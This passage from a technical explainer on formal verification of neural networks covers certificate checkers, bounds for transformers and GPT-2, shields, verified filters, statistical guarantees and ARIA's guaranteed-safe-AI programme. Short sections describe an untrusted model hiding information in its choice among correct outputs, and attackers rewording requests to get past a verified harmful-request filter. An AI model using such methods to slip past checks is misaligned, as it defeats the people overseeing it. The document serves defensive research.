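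A certificate proves a result only about the constraints it uses. If the verifier misreads a weight or negates the property incorrectly, the verdict can be wrong even when the multipliers are correct. The checker should therefore build the constraints itself from the network and property files. The checker also can't detect the rounding backdoor unless the constraints allow for rounding.

### How small a checker each family allows

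The less code a checker contains, the easier it is to inspect or even to verify formally.

| Family | What the certificate contains | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | learned clauses in order | follows forced true/false values to a contradiction |
| SMT with linear arithmetic | learned clauses and multipliers | also adds up constraints in exact fractions |
| MILP | cases, multipliers and a reason for each cut | also checks that each cut is valid |
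| Abstract interpretation | slopes and other choices made by the verifier | recomputes the bounds with safe rounding |
| BDDs, for a safety game | the winning region and the controller | checks that no step leads out of the region |

SAT solvers allow the smallest checker. To check the learned clause "v1 is false, or v5 is true" from the earlier example, a program assumes the opposite, v1 true and v5 false, and follows the original clauses to the same conflict. This takes no guessing or arithmetic. Checking a result for a network with real-valued inputs also requires multipliers, so the SMT checker is somewhat larger.

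MILP answers are harder to check in practice, because a commercial solver may simplify the problem or add cuts without recording why they are valid. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that MILP solvers with exact or conservative arithmetic performed poorly and that nobody had yet applied them to network verification. A user who needs a certificate can rule out the final cases with a separate linear-programming step, but then cannot use any cut that lacks a proof.

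For abstract interpretation, the checker can repeat the final calculation without rerunning the optimisation that found the best slopes. It still needs a correct rule for every type of layer, so it is larger than a checker that only adds up constraints.

You don't need to trust a BDD program if it outputs its winning region and controller, because a checker can verify them. For the water tank, the checker confirms that the starting state is one of the six winning states, that all six are safe, and that the controller's choice always leads to one of the six. A SAT solver can check this even when there are too many states to list, and it can produce a certificate for its own answer.

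Network verification competitions don't yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a long-term goal and cite three research projects on producing them, one by NeuralSAT's developers. Until then, someone who needs a checkable proof for a small ReLU network can use Marabou or PICID and accept that some queries will time out. For a larger network, the best available substitute is agreement between two verifiers that don't share a bounding library. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT do share one, so a bug in it could cause wrong answers from both.

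## Verifying transformers and language models

An ordinary ReLU network multiplies values that depend on the input only by fixed weights, while a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, also multiplies such values by each other. Verifiers can bound these products, but so far only in networks thousands of times smaller than current language models.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention heads then let each token draw on information from the others. In each head, fixed weights turn a token's numbers into a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant token j is to token i, the head multiplies the entries of i's query by the matching entries of j's key and adds up the products. Softmax turns the scores a1 to an into positive weights that add up to 1:

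s_j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_n))

The head's output is s1·v1 + … + sn·vn, where v1 to vn are the tokens' values. Here too, both factors in each product vary. Layer normalisation, applied before or after these steps, shifts and rescales each token's numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Exact solvers handle these operations poorly. In a ReLU network, fixing every neuron as on or off leaves a linear program, but in a transformer the products and exponentials remain. Winninger (2025) studies zonotopes with binary variables, which can represent more complicated sets than ordinary zonotopes. Existing methods for using them call a MILP solver and take exponential time, and Winninger's faster method may be too loose for language models. Most transformer verifiers therefore use abstract interpretation.

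### Enclosing a product

Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1. Two linear upper bounds on their product are

qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3, while the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two bounds swap values. The smaller of the two would be the best bound everywhere, but it isn't linear, and tracking both would double the number of combinations with each product.

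An earlier verifier by Shi and colleagues always used the first bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. If U1 and U2 are the bounds, the smaller one equals U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2). Replacing this ReLU with its lower line, which has a slope α between 0 and 1, gives the linear bound

(1 − α)·U1 + α·U2

With α = ½, the example gives qk ≤ 1, which is the true maximum, while either bound alone gives only qk ≤ 3. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust α by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

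Liu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and a width of 512, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each of 1,400 tests, one word's embedding could change, and the tool searched for the largest radius it could certify. With one layer, the new method did about as well as the old one. In the best cases, it certified a radius 3.6 times as large with six layers and about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. The classifiers other than TinyBERT used a simplified normalisation that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary transformers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) also mixes linear bounds on products and reports that the advantage grows with depth.

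Linear bounds still lose information when a token attends to itself. If q and k both equal t, their product is t², which can't be negative, but no mixture of the two linear lower bounds gives a minimum above −1. A polynomial zonotope solves this by storing t² as its own term, with a range from 0 to 1. But multiplying two zonotopes with 100 terms each can produce 10,000 terms, so tools keep the largest terms and merge the rest into an error term.

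### Enclosing softmax and layer normalisation

A token's softmax weight is largest when its score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. With two tokens whose scores range from −0.42 to 0.42, each weight lies between about 0.3 and 0.7. If both tokens have the value 10, the head's output must be 10 because the weights add to 1. Treating the weights as independent gives a range from 6 to 14.

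*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the attention output reaches its exact maximum and minimum when every score is at one of its limits. The output is largest when each score is at its upper limit if its token's value is above the output, and at its lower limit if the value is below. A verifier can therefore sort the n tokens by value and try about n cut-off points instead of 2^n combinations of limits.

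It also helps to bound the differences between scores, because the weights depend only on those differences. All of one token's scores share a query, so part of the uncertainty cancels when one score is subtracted from another. To determine only which token gets the largest weight, the verifier needs just the signs of these differences and can skip softmax.

Layer normalisation is hard to verify because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input. When a token's numbers are nearly equal, this division greatly magnifies small changes. But if each token has m numbers, every normalised value lies within √(m − 1) of 0 before the learned rescaling, however loose the bounds on earlier layers are. For the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a width of 768, this limit is 27.7.

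*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these facts on the output bounds of a two-layer transformer with about 1,200 parameters. The table gives the average width of those bounds for two input radii.

| Enclosure | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 63.7 | 76.6 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 1.1 | 4,481 |
| with the normalisation limit | 1.1 | 8.3 |
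| with weights that add up to 1 | 0.7 | 656 |
| with both | 0.7 | 7.6 |

At the small radius, the softmax constraint helps more. At the large radius, the normalisation limit keeps the bounds from growing extremely wide, but much of their remaining width is probably what normalisation allows for any input. Such bounds are sound but give little information about the particular input.

### Memory

Even when the bounds are tight enough, they may not fit on a graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate how many numbers CROWN has to store for a network with d layers of width h:

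M = (d + C)·h²

The d·h² part is the weights, and C is the number of coefficient matrices that the backward pass holds in memory at once. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the memory. The formula describes memory growth better than total memory use. For four layers of width 4,096 and C = 4, it gives about 0.5 gigabytes, but the measured peak was 3.8 gigabytes because the software also stores a lot of other data.

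Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models. Tensor parallelism splits the weights and the coefficient matrices. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. In deeper networks, exact bounds on the intermediate neurons would require extra communication, so the tool uses intervals there, which is why the bounds on the six-layer digit classifier became so loose.

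Full sharding splits only the weights. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before using it, and deletes that half afterwards. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds match those from a single GPU bit for bit. Among plain networks at least 4,096 neurons wide, peak memory fell by 34% for those with four layers and by 39% for one with eight. It barely fell for networks with 1,024 or fewer neurons per layer.

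With P GPUs, full sharding requires (d/P + 1 + C)·h² memory per GPU. Adding GPUs shrinks only the first term, so with C = 4, each GPU always needs at least five eighths of the original memory for a four-layer network and about a thirteenth for a 60-layer network. Sharding is therefore more promising for deep models.

During branch and bound, though, the slopes take up most of the memory, because every case in the batch has its own set. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Sharding the weights saved no memory. Cutting the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 reduced the peak to about 0.2 gigabytes, but less of the work ran in parallel. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have not yet divided the slopes between GPUs, which is the obvious next step.

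The only transformer they tried had about 75,000 parameters. Its weights fill 0.3 megabytes, but verification took about 1 gigabyte, and they first had to fix three incompatibilities in the software. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble running α-CROWN on BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model with 4.4 million parameters. They had to rewrite softmax and substitute a different activation function, which lowered the model's accuracy on their test set from 100% to 90%. Anyone planning to verify a transformer should first check that the tool supports the exact model.

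### Certifying GPT-2's next token

Zhang and colleagues have come closest to verifying a whole language model, in their work on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They used the version with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and asked whether its most likely next token stays the same when every number in the input's embeddings can change by up to a given radius. The table shows the results for 50 text samples at each radius. Verification took about 22 seconds per sample.

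| Radius | Certified | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Enclosing the layers one after another fails here because the errors build up too quickly. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate how the scores of the 20 most likely tokens respond to small changes in the input. This gives a linear approximation of the whole network, to which they add an error term for the network's curvature. A cruder bound covers the other 50,237 tokens. At radius 0.002, 90% of the samples passed the 20-token check alone, and 40% passed when the cruder bound was included.

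These results are not proofs, because a sound verifier needs an error term that can never be too small. Zhang and colleagues estimate theirs from 20 to 30 sampled inputs and multiply it by a safety factor. With an earlier factor of 1.5, attacks changed the next token on two samples that the method had certified. They raised the factor to 2 for GPT-2, and attacks then refuted none of the certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. Other failures are still possible, because the factor was only raised until the known ones disappeared.

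Their own data contain another apparent failure, on a four-layer test transformer with the factor of 1.5. In one setting, the method certified 34 of 40 attention patterns, but attacks had changed 8 of the 40, so at least two of the certificates must be false.

Zhang and colleagues note that a sound formula for the error term could replace the estimate. On the four-layer transformer, however, the formula gives values at least 75 times larger, and they grow about tenfold with each layer, from 1.15 to 10.7 to 125 at the smaller of the two radii tested. Certificates for a twelve-layer model would probably fail with this formula. The 40% figure is best read as a high-confidence estimate, like the sampled "proofs" that SobolBox reported in VNN-COMP.

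The certificates for GPT-2's first attention layer are more reliable because they use formulas throughout. At radius 0.001, the method proved in 70% of cases that the token with the largest attention weight stays the same. Attacks failed in 73% of cases, so these bounds are nearly as tight as possible.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, but only on attention in its second layer. That took about 2,700 seconds per sample, roughly 120 times as long as the same task on the smaller model, which has about a third as many parameters. The method certified 41% of cases, while attacks failed in 91%. These certificates also depend on the sampled error term.

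### Verifying one layer at a time

A verifier can handle larger models if it checks only part of each one. This approach can be used to test tools for interpreting language models. These tools are often small networks trained to imitate a layer, or to reconstruct its values, using features that people can label. For example, someone might read the labels to see whether a model is processing a dangerous topic. If the imitation is inaccurate, the labels describe a computation that the model doesn't perform.

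Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound this inaccuracy. They join the layer and its imitation into one network that outputs the difference between the two. A verifier proves an upper limit on the largest difference over a set of inputs, and attacks supply a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the imitations get worse there, and the rise in the upper limit is not due to loose bounds alone.

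At layer 6, certified training cut the proved limit on the difference by about 90%, and the retrained network used 81% fewer features per input. But the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of an input's 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 under all the allowed changes.

Ladner and Althoff verify single layers because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. They build each layer's input set around sampled values, so the proof holds only for that set, which may not contain everything the earlier layers can produce. To connect the proofs, each layer's proved outputs would have to fit inside the next layer's input set, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the sets are about five times too small for this.

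Another option is to change the model so that a solver can handle it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes GPT-2's normalisation after training and replaces some attention heads with short programs. It then verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks, for 1,280 specified prompts. The result applies only to that behaviour in the modified model.

### How far away current models are

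Formal verification does not yet scale to recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. Webrazzi's *Z.ai'dan 1 milyon token bağlam penceresine sahip açık ağırlıklı kodlama modeli* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, accepts a million tokens of context.

| | GPT-2 tests | Recent open-weight models | Ratio |
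|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | about 8,000 |
| Layers | 12 | 61 (Kimi K2) | about 5 |
| Input tokens | 8 (attention tests) | up to 1 million (GLM-5.2) | 125,000 |

The gap in parameters is mainly a problem of memory and computing time. Kimi K2 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, because it selects 8 of 384 sub-networks, called experts, in most layers. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but a verifier would have to bound every expert that some input in the set could select.

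The gap in depth may be harder to close, even though it looks smallest, because each layer enlarges the errors from earlier layers. A language model also produces its answer one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so verifying a 500-token answer means following 500 passes through the network, much as in a control loop.

The third gap concerns the set of inputs, and their length is part of the problem. A million tokens at Kimi K2's width of 7,168 make about 7 billion numbers. A full matrix of coefficients linking them to the same number of values in one later layer would take about 200 exabytes to store. A verifier could compute the matrix in pieces, but it would still have to do all the computation.

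Some architectures make long inputs easier to bound. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested how the certified radius changes when the altered token lies further back in the text. The radius from interval bounds collapsed within 128 tokens in two older recurrent designs, but it did not collapse in two state-space models that carry information forward with non-negative factors. A likely reason is that intervals lose precision when terms of opposite sign should cancel, and these factors never change a term's sign.

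Input sets can also be too small to be useful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The certified region therefore contains no other prompt that a user could type. For ordinary text input, the guarantee adds nothing to running the model once on the original prompt, though it could matter where something disturbs the embeddings directly. GPT-2 has about 4 × 10^37 possible eight-token prompts, and a guarantee for a small ball around one of them doesn't cover the others.

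*NLP verification* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between a region of embeddings and the sentences it should represent. One remedy is to build the region from real alternative wordings. Ladner and Althoff start with a region that encloses the embeddings of every synonym for each word. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), Chen, Ladner and colleagues aim to certify robustness to such substitutions in tasks like detecting toxic text. But these regions are much larger. When Zhang and colleagues enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence, the region was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball. They used it on the first layer of BERT-tiny.

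Inserting or deleting a word changes the input's length and shifts every later token, so a region around the original tokens can't represent these edits. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) presents a verifier designed for such edits, since most others allowed only substitutions of equal length.

### Can hardware and certified training close the gaps?

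There is a reasonable case that they can. Published tests typically use one or two GPUs or a single processor core, while developers train language models on thousands of GPUs, so verification could use far more hardware than it does now. Full sharding can divide the weights without loosening the bounds. Better algorithms have also cut the time for ACAS Xu proofs from hours to seconds. Certified training has made many image classifiers far easier to verify, and Ladner and Althoff's results show that it can help with components of language models too. If developers trained every layer this way, the proofs for single layers might eventually connect.

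The case against seems stronger for whole language models. More memory lets a verifier store larger bounds but doesn't tighten them, and loose bounds are already the main obstacle at 12 layers. Certified training tightens bounds but reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, De Palma's method lost about 23 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. A company is unlikely to accept a comparable loss in its main product. Nobody has yet shown that certified training works on a large language model, and every experiment on one would be very expensive.

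Some of the properties are also false. According to Ladner and Althoff, GPT-2 changes its predicted next token in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced by a synonym. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a different word can call for a different continuation. In those cases, no verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same, however much hardware it has. Someone would first have to specify which output changes are acceptable, and neither VNN-LIB nor any of the four solver families can directly express the constraint "the answer keeps its meaning".

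Hardware is therefore most likely to help with the parameter gap, and certified training is most likely to help with depth, at least for small models built to be verified. Neither extends a proof about one prompt to all the prompts users might write.

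## Guarantees for systems whose model is too large to verify

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can still prove properties of something smaller, such as a rule that blocks unsafe actions or the code the network writes. The table lists the main options.

| Approach | What has to be small enough to analyse | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | the model of the environment | that the real environment behaves like the model |
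| Verified filter | the filter | that the filter's input represents the text correctly |
| Checking the product | the product and its specification | that the specification captures what people want |
| Statistical guarantee | nothing, but the network has to run many times | what happens in rare or deliberately chosen cases |

### Shields for learned agents

A shield like the one for the water tank takes the same effort to compute whether the controller has a hundred parameters or a trillion. Only the environment has to be simple. A robot on a 100 × 100 grid with four possible headings has 40,000 states, but two such robots together have 1.6 billion. Designers therefore leave out of the environment model everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the robot's goal.

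Where accidents depend on chance, as on a slippery floor, a shield that allows no risk may block every action. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the agent a risk budget. Their model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions and the probability of each next state. For each state s, an algorithm computes β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. An agent with budget q may take an action only if it can assign a budget q(s′) to each possible next state s′ so that

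Σ P(s′)·q(s′) ≤ q, with q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

where P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′.

Suppose the budget is 5%, and a shortcut leads to an icy area with probability 10% and to safe ground otherwise. If β is 30% in the icy area, the shortcut uses 3 percentage points of the budget, so the shield allows it, leaving 2 for later. If β were 60%, the shortcut would use 6 percentage points, so the shield would block it.

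An agent that follows this rule stays within its original budget both during and after training. The proof requires an upper bound on β, but the usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches β from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. The shield therefore needs a variant that also bounds β from above.

Designers rarely know the exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a range for each one from data and assume the worst value in the range. For example, if an action caused no slip in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but at 99% confidence we can only say that the risk is below about 4.5%. It takes 459 trials without a slip to bring this limit below 1%. The guarantee then has two probabilities, such as "with 99% confidence, the chance of an accident is at most 1%".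 In their experiments, shields built on simple estimates could violate the safety requirement, while theirs met it and allowed more reward as the data grew.

A shield can also help an agent learn its task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. With shields set to a risk of 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. In a second task, where an opponent tried to catch the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape and its reward stayed low.

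Reward can suffer when the shield learns its model during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 21 configurations 100 times each. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations as an ideal "oracle" shield. But reward dropped when the shield first updated, after about 1,000 episodes, and recovered only as the agent adapted. With one method of estimating the probabilities, the agent almost never left the area around its starting point. A shield that blocks unfamiliar states also stops the agent from collecting the data needed to learn that they are safe.

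*ProSh* (2025) trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate risk, so it does not need a known model. Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, so the user again has to trust an unverified network. The theory also covers only environments without randomness.

For some physical systems, a backup controller can replace the table of states. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design in which the learned controller may act only while the backup could still recover. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The learned controller can hold this speed for another tenth of a second if the nearest obstacle is more than 11 metres away. The check is simple arithmetic, but someone has to establish that the brakes work this well on every road surface the car will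 drive on.

### A small verified filter

Shields are harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has a model of everything that could follow from a piece of text. A developer can instead put a small classifier in front of the language model to block dangerous requests, and verify the classifier.

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each. Their input is a 30-number embedding of the whole sentence. Networks this small are well suited to exact verifiers.

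A separate, much larger network e produces the embedding, so the filter's output on a sentence s is f(e(s)), where f is the classifier. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a verified network used this way as one component of a larger solution. A verifier can prove that f blocks every point in some region B of the 30-dimensional space. To conclude that the filter blocks every rewording of a dangerous request, we would also need to know that e places every rewording inside B, since an attacker only has to find one that lands outside.

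Testing sentences one at a time doesn't help much. Running e on a sentence shows whether its embedding lies in B, but running f as well gives the verdict directly, without any proof. The proof is useful mainly for untried sentences, and we don't know whether e maps those into B.

The embedding can also lose information that the filter needs. If a harmless sentence and a dangerous one have the same 30 numbers, no classifier that uses only those numbers can distinguish them, even a verified one.

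Counterexamples in safeNLP have a similar problem, because each one is a point in the embedding space and there may be no sentence that produces it. Most of the safeNLP properties in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on were false, but that doesn't tell us how often a user could get past the filter.

Closing the gap would mean bounding e over all the rewordings of interest, which again requires verifying a transformer. Without that bound, a verified filter mainly protects against small disturbances to the embedding itself.

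### Checking what the model produces

If a model writes code, a plan or a controller, verifying that output may be enough. For a proposed water-tank controller, a checker needs to examine only 12 transitions, one for each combination of six winning states and two demands.

*Natural Synthesis* shows that this works on a larger scale, since nuXmv confirmed GPT-5.5's circuits for most of the specifications. A larger language model would have made these checks harder only if it had written more complicated circuits. Anthropic's security proofs for open-source libraries apply the same strategy to software, because they are about the compiled code, not the model that wrote the proofs.

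The model can also supply a proof certificate or a control certificate along with the product. In ARIA's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann proposes that AI systems do the hard work of finding certificates while the checker stays small and trusted. This approach is limited when the product is itself a neural network, because a verifier can check a controller with a few dozen neurons but not one with a billion parameters.

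A product can meet its specification and still contain something unwanted. In the water tank, two of the six winning states allow either pump setting, so there are four correct controllers. An untrusted model could hide two bits of information in its choice among them, and it could hide far more in a long program. Ammann's 2025 reply suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the model can only give that solution or decline to answer. For the tank, the designer could add the rule "leave the pump off whenever both settings are safe". Uniqueness is much harder to achieve for ordinary software, because there are countless correct ways to write it. Ammann therefore also suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

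### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods treat the network as a black box, so they work on networks of any size that the owner can run enough times. Randomised smoothing and conformal prediction are two common examples.

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. If p is above ½, g's answer can't change within a distance of

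R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This formula is a theorem, but p has to come from sampling.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and f gives the same answer on all 1,000 noisy copies of an image. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9931, which gives R = 0.62. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, this distance covers every change of up to 2/255 per colour value, the smaller radius in the certified-training experiments. If f gave the same answer on 10,000 copies, R would rise only to 0.80.

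Like a proof of local robustness, this statement covers every input within the radius. But it concerns g rather than f, and it may be false if the sample was unlucky. Certifying 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence produces up to 10 false certificates on average. Each answer from g also takes many runs of f, which would require a lot of computation for a large language model.

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The user takes a calibration set of examples with known answers and computes an error score for each, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer. With 999 examples and a 95% target, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new input, the method returns every answer whose score is no higher than this threshold.

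The 95% is an average over cases, and it holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples. If medical emergencies make up 2% of the inputs, the method could miss the right answer in every emergency and still reach 95% overall. An attacker who chooses the inputs violates the assumption about their source. A proof avoids both problems because it covers every input in its set, including rare inputs and those chosen by an attacker.

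### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to extend these methods to powerful AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the outputs meet the specification. A gatekeeper lets an output through only if the verifier has approved it.

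Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the world model and the specification are the weak points. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers checked its software with a formal tool, but the proof did not show that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, perfect software would remove only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

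Biology is harder to model. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make something harmful, because the proof would require simulating the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would be just as difficult. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes.

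Supporters reply that Dickson sets the target too high. Martinez Suñé points out that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann argues that the world model needs to be sound but not precise. For example, it doesn't have to give an exact temperature if it gives a correct upper bound, such as 50 degrees. Abstract interpretation applies the same idea to programs.

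For a virus, Ammann proposes checking whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This check would reject some useful gene therapies and still miss some dangers. Dickson had noted that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence into cells. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, suggests a simpler specification in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the gatekeeper would block everything else. A verifier could handle this rule, but the proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement about what is harmful.

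Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper began, and later gave a critical talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls the proposal "vaporware" and doubts that anyone can build a world model that is both sound and tight enough to prove anything useful. That doubt is the strongest objection. A network verifier has the network's weights, so it can prove that its enclosure contains every output. Nobody has an equivalent description of the physical world, so experts have to judge from experiments whether a world model is sound.

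He also argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system while it runs. This is less convincing because the guarantee depends on the world model. Monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong, and a backup controller can then take over.

The two sides disagree less about scope than the argument suggests. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. Even in those areas, the solver may limit the approach, because certificates for neural controllers with six or eight state variables can take hours to verify, and a power grid has far more variables.

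### What ARIA has changed

ARIA's £59 million programme is the largest test of these ideas described here. It originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for this purpose. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

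The revised plan of May 2026 moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It also gave up the aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

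ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to Dickson's objections. Even so, the new focus avoids much of the modelling problem, because a program is already a formal object. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Formally verified software from HACMS withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Writing the proofs took experts a great deal of work, which ARIA hopes AI can now do.

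Physical applications still require a lot of human knowledge. To model the pharmaceutical supply chain, an ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in it. Dickson also questioned how a user could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, and Ammann's 2026 plan lists this as an unsolved problem.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified security software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page requires the builders to state their assumptions about the attacker, and schedules the work in eight-week cycles. ARIA has not yet announced the teams, so the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for has not happened. The attacks should provide evidence on the dispute, because any attack that succeeds without breaking a proof will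 expose a gap in the model or the specification.
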